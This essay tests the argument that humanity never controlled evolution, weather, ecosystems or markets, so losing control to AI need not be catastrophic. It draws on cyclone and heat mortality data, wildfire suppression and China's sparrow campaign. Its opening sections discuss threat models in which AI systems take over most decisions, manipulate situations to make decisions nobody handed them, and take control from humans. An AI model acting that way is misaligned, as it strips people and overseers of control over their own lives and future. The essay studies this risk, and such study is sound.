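# Evolution, weather, ecosystems and markets as evidence that lack of control need not be catastrophic

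## The claim that humanity has never been in control

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often say that humanity could lose control of its future. One reply is that humanity never had that control. Nobody directed human evolution, nobody controls the weather, nobody managed ecosystems for most of history, and no office sets most prices in a market economy. Yet there are more people than ever, and they live longer than their ancestors did. On this view, if people flourished for so long among forces they did not direct, one more such force need not ruin them. This never-in-control reply appears in forum posts and essays, usually as a passing remark rather than a worked-out argument.

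Here, an uncontrolled process is one whose overall course no person or group sets, even if people influence parts of it. A catastrophe is human extinction, or a lasting collapse of human welfare or influence across the world. A famine that kills a million people in one country is a terrible disaster, but not a catastrophe in this sense. The threshold matters because uncontrolled processes have caused many lesser disasters, and nobody who argues that humanity has never been in control denies this.

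### The argument and the reply

AI Impacts, a research group that collects and dissects arguments about AI, has set out the worry in a plain form. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, which Katja Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in 2024, starts from the self-driving car ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Human control of a car may soon become a disadvantage, and so become rare, and the same could happen wherever people now use their judgment. The argument has five steps:

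1. AI systems become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
2. People therefore hand most decisions to AI systems, at least where competence matters.
3. AI systems can also take decisions that nobody handed to them, because better decision-making lets them manipulate situations.
4. Once AI systems make most decisions, humans lose control of the future.
5. A future that humans do not control is bad by human values.

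The AI systems need not think better than people for this to work; being cheaper or faster might be enough. One illustration AI Impacts quotes, from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, is of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult on his side. He has to hire someone to run it, but he can't tell from interviews or work trials which applicants mean him well and which are only pretending.

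Much of the dispute concerns the first four steps. Alongside its own argument, for instance, AI Impacts lists the counterargument that people already own software that is far better than they are at its job and makes many "decisions" as it runs, and that owning it has not generally disempowered them. That is a reason to doubt step 4. The never-in-control reply is compatible with step 4, except perhaps for the word "lose". It is an objection to step 5, on the grounds that the past was once the future, no one controlled it, and it did not turn out badly.

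Written out as premises, the reply runs:

1. No person or group has ever set the overall course of evolution, the weather, ecosystems or prices, though these shaped human life profoundly.
2. Humanity survived these processes and, by most measures, came to thrive among them.
3. So a future that humans do not control is not bad merely because they do not control it.
4. A world in which AI makes most decisions would be one more process whose overall course nobody sets.
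5. So lacking control of AI need not be catastrophic.

Line 3 follows from the first two, and it refutes step 5 as AI Impacts first worded it, because one clear exception disproves a general rule. But AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* makes a weaker claim, that a future without human control will "probably" be bad. (A separate argument in the same list, in which events come to move too fast for people to make real choices, ends on almost the same step.) Exceptions don't refute this weaker claim. Against it, evolution, weather, ecosystems and markets count only as a track record, which is informative only if the new case is similar enough to them.

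The conclusion has a similar weakness. Many people who fear AI would accept that lack of control "need not be catastrophic", but someone deciding how much to worry needs to know whether catastrophe is likely. To support the conclusion that it "probably will not be" catastrophic, line 4 would need to be strengthened to say that AI resembles the earlier processes in whatever respect made them survivable. Lines 1 to 3 don't specify what that respect was.

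### Who holds the first premise, and what they conclude from it

Ben Garfinkel, who posts as bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that humanity has never been in control. He points out that, over the past ten thousand years, no one decided that settled farming would displace hunting and gathering, that states would grow more complex, that slavery would become common or that disease would take off. He adds that no one chose the transition to the modern world, or even understood it much. He writes that "no generation ever really gets to choose the future" as long as competitive pressure or random drift stays strong. He allows for exceptions, such as the early Christians, whose influence lasted.

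Garfinkel still sees reasons to worry about AI, but he finds the phrase "losing control of our future" ambiguous if there was little control to lose, and he offers three more precise worries in its place. Even the most powerful individuals might have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them. Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Or humanity might miss a rare opportunity to take control of its future for the first time, by coordinating strongly and then locking some things in. He notes that all three could happen even if AI systems do roughly what their users intend. A missed opportunity might resemble the failure of the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons, which had much more to do with politics than with the bomb's design.

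In the discussion under his post, he says explicitly that he is not playing down the danger and that AI progress "could conceivably lead to a future that is super alienating and bad". He thinks the result could be much worse by present values than farming was by the values of hunter-gatherers. But he says that whether the outcome will be worse is a separate question from whether people will have less freedom to choose it. This distinction seriously weakens the quick version of the reply, because people could have had almost no freedom to choose the last ten thousand years, have almost none to choose the next hundred, and still find the first period tolerable and the second dreadful.

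It also exposes a weakness in line 2. Garfinkel agrees with a commenter that AI could lead to possibilities that people today would endorse much less, and adds that the same was true of agriculture, judged by the values of hunter-gatherers. So the judgment that things went well comes from descendants whose values the process helped to form. Someone who judges outcomes by present values needs a further argument to rely on that judgment.

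Some of the people who responded to Garfinkel accepted his account of history but argued that misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with what people want) could still destroy humanity's potential to control its future, even if humanity has never had that control. One commenter went further, suggesting it was plausible that AI will take control one way or another, so that shaping the handover is the first and last chance humanity gets.

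Edward Lee, an engineer who has written software for some 40 years, reaches the same premise from Darwinian evolution. In *Are We Losing Control?*, Lee (2021) criticizes "digital creationism", his term for the belief that technology results from top-down intelligent design. He thinks programmers are closer to agents of mutation, because their languages, libraries and tools shape the product more than their deliberate decisions do. The culture into which they release it then determines much of what happens next. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who observed that fishing boats in Brittany are all copied from other boats. A badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two and is never copied, so in that sense the sea designs the boats. Lee also questions who "we" might be, and calls the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything "patently absurd". He concludes,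 "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have."

Despite that sentence, Lee does not fully endorse the never-in-control reply. He also writes that the risk of an Orwellian state or a corporate Big Brother is very real. He urges people not to give up, because they can nudge the process with incentives and penalties, just as gentle nudging can change a supertanker's course. He would aim laws not only at technology companies but also at how people use technology and at educating the public. Someone who thought uncontrolled processes were harmless would have no reason to nudge them. And if the nudges do move the process in the direction somebody intended, that person has some control, so "never" is too strong.

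The economist Robin Hanson comes closer to using the premise as reassurance. In *No One Rules The World*, he argues that coordination is very hard, and that new technology has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it enough, whatever everyone else thought. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he compares the fear of a sudden AI takeover with the prospect that humanity's descendants will in any case hold different values and outmatch the people of today, and he finds only a few differences. In the AI scenario, the descendants are made of metal and mathematics, change comes much faster (implausibly so, he thinks), and a single AI would be less likely than a whole world to preserve the property rights of obsolete humans. The last difference is large, because property rights might help keep people safe in a world they do not run. In *Does AI Risk "Other" the AIs?*, Joe Carlsmith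 takes an interest in Hanson's claim that human values changed more through competition and contingency than through reflection. But he thinks Hanson misses much of the core worry, which is whether the protections against murder and violent disempowerment would still bind if AIs held most of the hard power.

Garfinkel and Lee supply the first premise but rightly do not conclude that lacking control is harmless. A village on a flood plain has never controlled the river, and the river can still destroy it. A long history without control shows that lacking control was compatible with what happened, which includes plague and famine as well as population growth and longer lives. To draw the comforting conclusion, one would need to know why the good outcomes occurred and whether some other kind of control contributed to them.

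### What control is

The claim that humanity has never been in control is hard to assess without a clear definition of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that even people who write at length about losing control seldom define it, and cites Lee's essay as an example of the view that there was no control to lose. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion.

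Each part of that definition rules something out. Faster-than-light travel is outside anyone's control because it is unattainable. A lottery winner did not control the draw, because she could not repeat the win. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever people do. That lack of control is clearly harmless because people get the sunrise they want anyway, whereas getting food depends on what they do.

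Chin and colleagues think control has four requirements. First, whoever is in control must be able to set goals, and to drop or replace them when they fail. Second, there must be a working control loop, in which someone or something senses the situation, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again to see what the intervention changed. Third, the controller needs what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, a range of responses wide enough to match the range of disturbances. A heating system lacks it if the heater is too weak for a blizzard, or if the thermostat reads the temperature only once a year. Fourth, the parts must serve the goals of the whole. If a delivery driver steals the parcels, the company has lost control of its deliveries, even though the driver still controls where the parcels go.

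They write the central idea as a function, f(g, s), where g is a goal and s is a system for reaching it (a machine, a method, an organisation). The value is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. A person is in control *of goal g* if at least one system available to her gives f(g, s) = yes. So she can be in control of one goal but not another, even when one is a step towards the other. This definition is useful here because the claim that "humanity has never been in control" does not specify a goal.

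Goals also come in levels, from day-to-day operations through tactics and strategy to what Chin and colleagues call ideals. Their example is the *Titanic*. If four of its watertight compartments had flooded, the crew would have lost control of them, but the ship would probably still have sailed on to New York. The iceberg opened five, but with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably still have reached New York, though late and cold. Losing control at one level therefore need not stop people from achieving their goals at the level above, and no one has control at every level all the time.

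On the largest scale, Chin and colleagues seem to contradict Garfinkel outright. They say that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" in setting and achieving its goals. Their best evidence is the ozone layer, which shows a complete control loop on a planetary scale: people detected the thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban, and the layer is gradually recovering. But the same part of their paper describes humanity as an entity with no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives, whose goals emerge from the dealings of billions of people. By that description, the ozone treaty looks like an exception, and "in the driver's seat" overstates people's control over how states or factories came about. Garfinkel's view is more convincing on the long-run course of history, though Chin and colleagues are right that people have set and reached many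 narrower goals, some of them very large.

*The Choice Transition*, an essay on how deliberate choice might come to shape history, takes a position between them. It argues that people today cannot coordinate well enough to fully choose their path, but are not fully blind either. It also sorts the forces that limit human choice roughly into those that people chose once and cannot easily change, those that emerge unchosen from large-scale human interaction, and natural forces. Prices belong with the emergent forces and the weather with the natural ones. The reply groups them together as things nobody controls, even though prices come from human activity.

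### Rain and irrigation

A farmer has no system that can reliably make rain fall on her field in June, but she may have one that can reliably bring in a harvest, such as a canal. She checks the soil, opens the sluice if it is too dry, and checks again the next day, all without affecting the rain.

If the farmer could make it rain, she would control the process. Her canal instead gives her control of exposure, meaning how far the process can hurt her. Shelter, storm warnings, medicine and insurance also provide control of exposure. Like any other control, it comes in degrees and has limits. A reservoir that carries the farm through one dry summer may be empty by the third, which is a failure of requisite variety. Control of exposure also depends on other things going right. As Chin and colleagues remark, a farmer who cannot cook will stay hungry however good the harvest.

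Given this distinction, line 1 of the reply needs qualifying. "Humanity never controlled the weather" is true of the process but partly false of exposure wherever people have built canals and granaries. If people did well because of the canals, they flourished with control over the goals that mattered most to them, which lends little support to the idea that people can do without control altogether.

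The argument from AI Impacts also involves a broader loss of control than being unable to control the weather. In step 2 people hand over most decisions, with no exception for when to open the sluice, how much grain to store or whom to insure. People who couldn't control drought still made those decisions themselves. Garfinkel touches on this in a footnote about *The Matrix*, the film in which machines keep people inside a simulation. He says those people may not have much less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but they certainly have much less control over their own lives. Control of exposure is mostly control of that everyday kind, and a person could lose it without any change in humanity's control over the long-run future.

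The main objection to the reply is that an advanced AI, unlike a drought, might have a use for the farmer's water if it is goal-directed, meaning that it selects actions because they lead to some outcome and changes them when they stop doing so. Natural selection is not goal-directed, although it is an optimizer, which is anything that searches among possibilities and keeps those that score higher on some measure. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists reasons why people expect superhuman AI to be goal-directed, including that such behaviour is economically valuable and that training may produce it even when nobody intends it, though Grace lists them in order to look for holes. If the expectation is right, the farmer's problem would be less like a dry year and more like a rival upstream who wants the same river and digs deeper every time the farmer does. The physicist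 Max Tegmark has warned of minds that care less about people than people cared about mammoths. The Internet Governance Project, an academic group that studies internet policy, quotes him and rejects the premise, arguing that humans decide what tasks AI performs and that AI does not "care" about anything except what people tell it to. Whether advanced AI would be goal-directed is therefore disputed, but if it would be, none of the four old processes is a close match for it.

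Whether those processes offer any comfort depends on three questions, and the answers need not be the same for each of them.

The claim that humanity has never been in control is too vague to assess unless it specifies a goal and who could or could not achieve it. People may have had no control over a storm's path but a good deal over how many people it killed. Control can also differ between people, since even when no one sets the price of food, a rich household may be able to choose what it eats while a poor one cannot.

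When a process that nobody directs benefits people, as when rain grows crops, it is evidence that such processes can be good for them. But rain also floods fields, and where people prospered by defending themselves against a process, they did well because of their defences. Those cases are an argument for keeping control over how exposed people are.

Chin and colleagues hold that every complex system suffers failures, and that the important distinction is between failures that die down and failures that grow. Most past droughts and epidemics died down, perhaps because of a physical limit on the process, human defences, the spread of people over many places that did not all fail at once, or luck. These would not all apply equally well to AI. Canals, for example, succeed partly because digging them does not affect whether it rains.

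## Weather: fewer deaths without control of the storms

Weather is the clearest of the four cases. A storm has no aim, and it doesn't change in response to human defences in ways that make them less effective, which is called counter-adaptation. Nobody has managed to steer a storm, although the United States government spent two decades trying to weaken them. Yet recorded deaths from weather disasters fell by about two thirds between the 1970s and the 2010s. That looks like good evidence for the never-in-control reply, so it matters what caused the fall.

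### Why nobody can steer a storm

Hurricanes are hard to control partly because of their energy. As water vapour condenses into cloud and rain, a mature hurricane releases heat at about 600 trillion watts, well over a hundred times the rate at which the world generates electricity. Only a fraction of one per cent of that drives the winds, but that is still roughly a trillion watts, which no machine could counter directly.

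The other part is prediction. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted to rerun part of a computer simulation of the weather, so he typed in numbers from an earlier printout. The printout gave three decimal places (0.506), but the computer had stored six (0.506127). The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until the two had nothing in common. In 1963 Lorenz published the mathematics behind this, showing that equations with no randomness in them can magnify a tiny difference in starting conditions until it dominates the result.

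A simple model shows why better instruments extend forecasts only modestly. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every *d* days. A forecast that starts with error *e* stays useful until the error reaches some limit *E*, which takes *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days. If *d* is two, halving the starting error adds two days, and cutting it tenfold adds less than a week. The gains are smaller in the real atmosphere because errors in small features, such as single thunderstorms, grow within hours, so each finer layer of measurement adds less time than the one before. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at around two weeks.

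Because of this sensitivity, a small nudge could in principle move a hurricane a long way, but nobody could control the storm without knowing in advance where the nudge would send it. Choosing one that sends the hurricane out to sea would require a forecast good enough to separate the nudge's effects from those of every other small disturbance.

### Project Stormfury

The American attempt, Project Stormfury, ran from 1962 to 1983 and hoped to use the storm's own energy. According to NOAA, the US agency for weather and the oceans, the plan was for aircraft to drop silver iodide into the clouds just outside the eyewall, the ring of violent thunderstorms around a hurricane's calm centre. The silver iodide would freeze supercooled water (water still liquid below its freezing point), releasing heat that would strengthen those clouds. They would then compete with the eyewall until a new eyewall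 formed further out. Air circling at a larger radius moves more slowly, just as a spinning skater slows down when she extends her arms, so the strongest winds should drop. Damage rises so steeply with wind speed that even a 10% reduction would have been worthwhile.

The project seeded four hurricanes on eight days, and on four of those days the winds fell by 10 to 30%. The results looked promising, but the sample was tiny for twenty years of work. Over time the project further restricted where and when it could seed hurricanes. NOAA describes several plans in the early 1970s to move operations to the Pacific, where there would have been more storms suitable for seeding, but none went ahead.

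Researchers then took better instruments into unseeded hurricanes. They saw eyewalls move outward in Anita (1977), David and Frederic (1979) and Allen (1980), just as in the seeded storms, and found too few supercooled droplets for seeding to work, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The rise and fall of Project Stormfury*. NOAA gives the same two reasons for doubting the early results: hurricanes contain too much natural ice and too little supercooled water, and researchers could not tell the effects of seeding from hurricanes' natural behavior.

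The second, more instructive reason is that Stormfury seeded four hurricanes without a good comparison group, so nobody could tell what the seeding had changed or use the results to adjust it. For years, people could reasonably believe they were weakening hurricanes when they probably weren't.

### Fewer deaths, with a large exception

So people have had to live with the storms they get. The standard count of the disasters and deaths is the *Atlas of Mortality and Economic Losses from Weather, Climate and Water Extremes* (Douris and Kim, 2021), published by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate. The Atlas draws on EM-DAT, an international disaster database, and reports 11,072 weather, climate and water disasters from 1970 to 2019, with 2.06 million deaths. The last column below subtracts the deaths from the ten deadliest events on its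 list, counting each event in the decade it began.

| Decade | Recorded disasters | Recorded deaths | Deaths outside the ten deadliest events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 711 | 556,000 | 127,000 |
| 1980s | 1,410 | 667,000 | 117,000 |
| 1990s | 2,250 | 329,000 | 160,000 |
| 2000s | 3,536 | 329,000 | 191,000 |
| 2010s | 3,165 | 185,000 | 129,000 |

Ten events account for about 65% of all deaths in the fifty years, and the last column shows no downward trend. The total fell because fewer events killed a hundred thousand people or more. Four of the ten were African droughts that began between 1973 and 1983. War and government policy helped turn those droughts into famines, so better defences against weather don't explain the whole fall.

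The table probably also understates the improvement. The world's population roughly doubled over the period, so a constant number of deaths means a falling death rate. WMO's *Weather-related disasters increase over past 50 years* (2021) attributes the fivefold rise in disasters partly to better reporting, along with climate change and more extreme weather. Records from the early decades therefore probably omit many small floods and the people who drowned in them.

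A better measure is the share of people in a disaster's path who died. Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, took 16,412 events between 1980 and 2016 from the reinsurer Munich Re's records. They drew a circle around the centre of each event, used population maps to estimate how many people lived inside it that year, and divided the reported deaths by that number. Since nobody knows the true affected area for most disasters, they repeated this with radii from 50 to 400 km. Averaged over the radii, the death rate fell about 6.5-fold between 1980–1989 and 2007–2016. Total deaths showed no significant trend, so the fall in risk per person roughly offset the growth in the number of people exposed.

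The size of that fall depends on some choices of method. Formetta and Feyen used the median event in each year, so their rate describes a typical flood or windstorm and is barely affected by the giant disasters that dominate the WMO totals. Their data also include no drought deaths. But the death rate fell for every radius they tried. It fell most steeply in poorer countries, although at the end of the period it was still 4.4 times the rate in richer ones.

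Heat is the large exception to the decline in deaths. Formetta and Feyen found no clear relation between a country's wealth and its death rate in heatwaves, and they suspect that poor countries fail to record many of these deaths. Heat kills mostly by worsening existing illnesses, so researchers estimate the toll from the statistical link between temperature and mortality. The Lancet Countdown, a research collaboration on climate and health, used this method in its latest assessment and associated heat with about 540,800 deaths a year from 2016 to 2023, with a record 710,000 in 2023 (Mail & Guardian, *Climate change puts SA’s young and old at greater risk*, 2026). That annual average is about 36% higher than the assessment's figure of 398,400 for 2006 to 2015 (the Saudi newspaper Okaz, 2026).

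A modelled estimate and a list of recorded disasters measure different things, and part of the rise must come from population growth and ageing. Still, the estimate for one average year is nearly three times the deaths that EM-DAT recorded from all weather disasters in the entire 2010s.

Heat still kills many people in rich countries. Barnes, Masselot and colleagues (2026), in *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*, estimated 50,391 heat deaths in 854 European cities between June and August 2026. On the same kind of estimate, the next worst summers were 2022, with 29,000 deaths, and 2003, with 28,000, according to Grist's *Europe’s hottest summer ever was also its deadliest* (2026). All but about 6,000 of the people who died in 2026 were over 65. Grist also cites American research in which air conditioning cut heat deaths by more than half. Air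 conditioning is much less common in Europe, and many of the people who needed it did not have it.

### Bhola and Amphan

Two cyclones in the Bay of Bengal, fifty years apart, show how people's protection from storms changed. The Bhola cyclone struck what is now Bangladesh on the night of 12 November 1970. Its sustained winds peaked at around 240 km/h. It arrived near high tide and drove a surge of up to 10 metres over low islands and river flats. Some 3.6 million people lived in the area it hit directly. Forecasters had seen the storm coming, but official warnings went out only that day, in a code of danger signals that many villagers did not understand. Neil Frank and S. A. Husain estimated in 1971 that over 90% of the people in the area knew about the storm, but about 1% took refuge in a strong building. Most had no such building within reach. Douris and Kim list 300,000 deaths, and other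 estimates go up to half a million.

Amphan was even stronger at sea in May 2020, with winds of about 270 km/h. Forecasters followed it for days before it came ashore. Bangladesh opened more than 14,000 shelters, many of them schools, and moved about 2.4 million people into them during a pandemic. The storm affected around 10 million people in the country and killed 26.

The shelters account for only part of the difference. Amphan's winds had weakened to around 160 km/h by landfall, and its surge was roughly half the height of Bhola's. It also came ashore in India, where it killed several times as many people as in Bangladesh. Cyclone Sidr is a fairer comparison, because it hit the Bangladeshi coast directly in November 2007 with winds at least as strong as Bhola's. It killed about 3,400 people, around one for every ninety who died in 1970.

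From 1972 the Red Cross and the government built up a network of volunteers, who now number more than 70,000 and go from house to house with flags and megaphones when a cyclone approaches. Bangladesh also built raised concrete shelters and coastal embankments. This took decades, and in 1991, when there were still far too few shelters, a cyclone killed 138,866 people in the country. Neighbouring Myanmar had done much less. Cyclone Nargis hit its main delta in May 2008, six months after Sidr, and killed 138,366 people, about forty times as many as Sidr. Nargis took an unusual path, towards people with little experience of cyclones, but the storm's violence alone does not explain so large a difference.

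The pattern seems to hold more widely, though the evidence is weaker. WMO's *Weather forecasts and early warnings* reports that disaster mortality is nearly six times higher in countries with limited or moderate warning systems than in countries with good ones. Countries with good systems also tend to have better roads, houses and hospitals, so the warnings can't explain the whole gap. WMO's *Economic costs of weather-related disasters soars but early warnings save lives* (2023) says that enormous death tolls in Bangladesh and Myanmar "are now thankfully history", but that claim is too confident because warnings and shelters work only as long as somebody maintains them.

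### A hazard that does not respond to defences

Between 1970 and 2020, people in Bangladesh gained control over their exposure to cyclones, though not over the cyclones themselves. They could do so gradually because storms do not adapt to shelters. A concrete floor that stands above the surge in one storm will stand above an equal surge in the next, however many people have learned to climb up to it. Engineers could study what failed in 1970 and 1991, fix it, and expect the repairs to keep working against similar storms. The same gradual approach gives less lasting protection against bacteria, which evolve resistance to drugs.

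People do respond to the defences, however. An embankment makes a flood plain look safe, so more families and factories move there, and a flood that tops the embankment then does more damage than it would have before the embankment was built. Growth in exposed property is one reason recorded economic losses rose sevenfold from the 1970s to the 2010s, even as deaths fell.

This result only partly supports the reply that humans were never in control. People came to live more safely beside a powerful process they cannot direct, but they did so by deciding for themselves where to build, when to evacuate and whom to warn.

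### How far climate change alters the case

All of this assumes that future storms will resemble past ones. Engineers, for example, choose a shelter's height from the record of earlier surges. Human-caused warming weakens that assumption, by different amounts for different hazards. The case is strongest for heat. Barnes and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the 2026 deaths in European cities to human-caused warming, and Douris and Kim cite research concluding that Japan's heatwave of July 2018 could not have happened without it. For rain, they cite an estimate that warming added about 15% (range 8 to 19%) to the downpour from Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. They regard the influence on droughts as less clear and say that less is known about how warming affects tropical cyclones themselves, but higher seas mean that any cyclone's surge starts from a higher level.

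People have therefore changed the weather without controlling it. Nobody set out to make summers hotter, and governments can only slowly and partly limit the heat by cutting emissions. The Mail & Guardian reports that action since 2016 has lowered the warming projected for the end of the century from 3–3.5°C to 2.6–3.4°C, a modest change for a decade of diplomacy and investment.

A warmer climate still does not adapt to people's defences as an opponent would. Preparations in Europe did not cause the heat of summer 2003, and Bangladesh's embankments are not causing the sea to rise. Air conditioning comes closest to a defence that strengthens the hazard, because it adds to warming wherever fossil fuels supply the power, but each machine's effect is tiny and spread over the whole planet, and cleaner electricity removes most of it. Defences can still go out of date as the climate warms. An embankment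 built to hold back the worst surge of the twentieth century may be too low for the same storm on a higher sea, and somebody has to notice this and pay to raise it before the storm arrives.

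## Ecosystems: what happened when people took control and when they did not

Ecosystems are better evidence for the never-in-control reply than storms, because people could not live without ecosystems. Insects pollinate many crops. Fungi, worms and bacteria turn dead matter into soil, wetlands slow and filter the water that reaches rivers, and birds and bats eat crop pests. Ecologists call these benefits ecosystem services. Farmers and beekeepers manage small parts of this, but nobody runs the whole, and for most of history people were unaware of much of it.

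People often find out what a species did for them only after losing it. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research on several such losses. Malaria increased after mosquito-eating amphibians declined, farmers turned to polluting chemicals after losing bats, and more people died after vultures, which had disposed of carcasses, disappeared.

Replacing these services is hard even on a small scale. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona covering a little over a hectare, with its own farm, rainforest and miniature ocean. Its designers meant it to keep them alive for two years, but microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen faster than the plants made it. Within sixteen months oxygen had fallen from 21% of the air to about 14%, and the managers had to pump more in. The pollinating insects died out, while ants and cockroaches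 multiplied.

### How successful control can make a system fragile

The ecologists Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, offered a general explanation of why attempts to manage nature go wrong. By command and control they meant picking out something troublesome, such as floods, pests or fires, and forcing it down. This approach assumes that the problem is simple and clearly bounded, with effects roughly proportional to causes. When it isn't, events tend to follow a sequence:

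1. Managers suppress the troublesome variable, and at first they succeed.
2. The system varies less. The small disturbances stop, and so does anything useful they were doing.
3. The system becomes less resilient, meaning less able to absorb a shock without turning into something else. Meanwhile the agency in charge concentrates on efficiency and cuts back on monitoring, and people invest on the assumption that the control will last.
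4. A disturbance arrives that is too big to suppress, and it does more damage than the small ones would have done.

The early success is what makes this hard to notice. The number that managers watch keeps improving while the system behind it gets worse.

The standard example of people taking control of an ecosystem is fire suppression in the dry forests of western North America. *Examining Historical and Current Mixed-Severity Fire Regimes* recounts that a fire burned 1.2 million hectares of Idaho and Montana in two days in 1910, and that the United States responded with a policy of aggressive suppression. In 1935, according to a USDA Forest Service history, the service told its crews to control each fire by the first 10 a.m. after it was reported or, failing that, by 10 a.m. the next day. American crews now stop about 98% of wildfires before they reach 100 acres (40 hectares), according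 to PreventionWeb's *Fighting every wildfire ensures the big fires are more extreme*.

A mild fire scars a tree without killing it, so tree rings record the earlier fires. *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries* (Wion, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) uses scarred trees from 110 sites in the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico. Between 1508 and 1899 a large fire came about every three years, and the longest gap was 12 years. Then there was no significant fire for 78 years. The old fires had cleared out dead wood and small trees, and without them fuel built up. Since 1995, fires that kill most or all of the trees have burned a quarter of the 240,000-hectare landscape, including 35 of the 110 sites, where trees had survived repeated fires for centuries. Wion and colleagues repeatedly placed severe burns of the modern size at random on the map,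 and every arrangement burned at least one of the sites. Fires like these are therefore very unlikely to have happened there in the previous five centuries. At the present rate, about half of today's dry conifer forest will remain by 2055.

Besides adding fuel, fire suppression changes which fires spread. Crews can easily put out mild fires but not the worst ones, so the fires that escape them are disproportionately severe. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) isolated this effect by simulating thousands of fires that differed only in how people fought them. Under maximum suppression, the largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% without suppression. Maximum suppression also raised average severity by as much as about a century of drying would under a high-emissions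 scenario.

In the same simulations, though, suppression reduced the total area burned. Fires were least severe under a different kind of control, in which crews let gentle fires burn and concentrated on the fiercer ones they could still stop. For most levels of dryness and fuel, that policy produced a smaller share of severe burning than leaving every fire alone.

Real forests are also more complicated than the four steps. The last large fire in the Jemez Mountains came in 1899, before the national policy existed. Wion and colleagues attribute the lack of fire since then to livestock, which ate the grass that carried fires, and the end of burning by Indigenous peoples, as well as suppression. Climate matters too. *Fire lines adjacent to aspen are unlikely to hold*, a 2026 paper, cites an estimate that the dryness of the air explains 56% of the variation in area burned in the western United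 States from 1984 to 2020. The trend also differs by region. *Are High-Severity Fires Burning at Much Higher Rates Recently than Historically* lists regions, including the northern Rockies and the Pacific Northwest, where researchers found no significant rise in severe fire. Some high-elevation forests have always burned severely and grown back.

The example still supports the reply to some extent, since a century of determined control left some forests in a worse state than before. But Indigenous people lit many of the earlier fires, so the forest that did well was partly managed. Holling and Meffe still recommend management. Their "Golden Rule" is that managers should preserve the important kinds and ranges of natural variation, which in a dry forest means lighting some fires on purpose and letting others burn.

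### China's campaign against sparrows

In 1958 the Chinese government set out to eliminate flies, mosquitoes and rats because they spread disease, and sparrows because they eat grain. Biologists objected that sparrows also eat the insects that destroy grain, and feed them to their young. One of them, Zhu Xi, warned Mao Zedong that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried the same thing in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and ended up importing sparrows. Mao went ahead, and people smashed nests and banged pots to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. Within two years they had killed roughly two billion. Insects swarmed in 1959, and in March 1960 Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs as a target of the campaign. By then China was in a famine that killed between 16.5 and 45 million people.

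Historians had long suspected a connection, and Frank and colleagues tried to measure it. Nobody had counted sparrows in the 1950s, so they estimated how well each county suited the birds from modern sightings and data on climate, soil and elevation. For harvests they used county gazetteers, local histories that committees compiled decades later, when officials had less reason to inflate the figures. They compared how harvests changed after 1957 in 610 rural counties, some better suited to sparrows than others. This removes the effect of anything that hit every county equally in a given year, and of any fixed difference between counties, such as better soil.

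Before the campaign, harvests in counties that suited sparrows were not falling relative to the others. From 1958 to 1961, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost an extra 5.3% of its rice and 8.7% of its wheat. In 1960, the worst year of the famine, such a county had 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people, or 9.6% of that year's average death rate. Scaled up to the whole country, these losses come to about 27 million tons of grain, a fifth of the output lost during the famine, and nearly two million deaths.

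The national totals are less certain than the comparison between counties. No one kept systematic records of insect outbreaks, so the link from missing sparrows to lost grain is an inference, though a plausible one. Scaling up to national totals also requires assuming that the damage grew in proportion to a county's suitability. When suitability is treated as a continuous measure in this way, the effect on deaths is clear in 1960 but too imprecise to distinguish from zero when averaged over 1958 to 1961. Frank and colleagues also doubt that killing sparrows would have caused so many deaths if the state procurement system had not kept taking grain from counties with failing harvests.

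Chin and colleagues define control so that people can have it over one goal but not another. The government had a great deal of control over the number of sparrows, but very little over the size of the harvest, which it killed the sparrows to protect. Similarly, the fire crews could put out almost any individual fire but could not keep the forest standing.

People have also controlled ecosystems successfully, so citing only the failures would be misleading. Farming takes over ecosystems, and it feeds far more people than wild land could. In 2011 the United Nations declared the world free of rinderpest, a virus that had killed cattle across Africa and Asia. Farmers turned out not to need anything the virus did, and nothing like the sparrow disaster followed. The record suggests that taking over a system quickly, everywhere at once, with little idea of what its parts do, can be worse than not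 controlling it at all, but it doesn't support a rule that people should leave ecosystems alone.

### What "self-regulating" can mean

A stronger version of the reply would be that ecosystems regulate themselves and so need no one in control. They do regulate themselves to some extent. When rabbits multiply, foxes have more to eat, so they multiply too, and the rabbits decline. Many ecologists once thought that a richer web of such relationships made an ecosystem more stable, a view that *Stability of large systems* traces to Robert MacArthur in 1955 and G. Evelyn Hutchinson in 1959.

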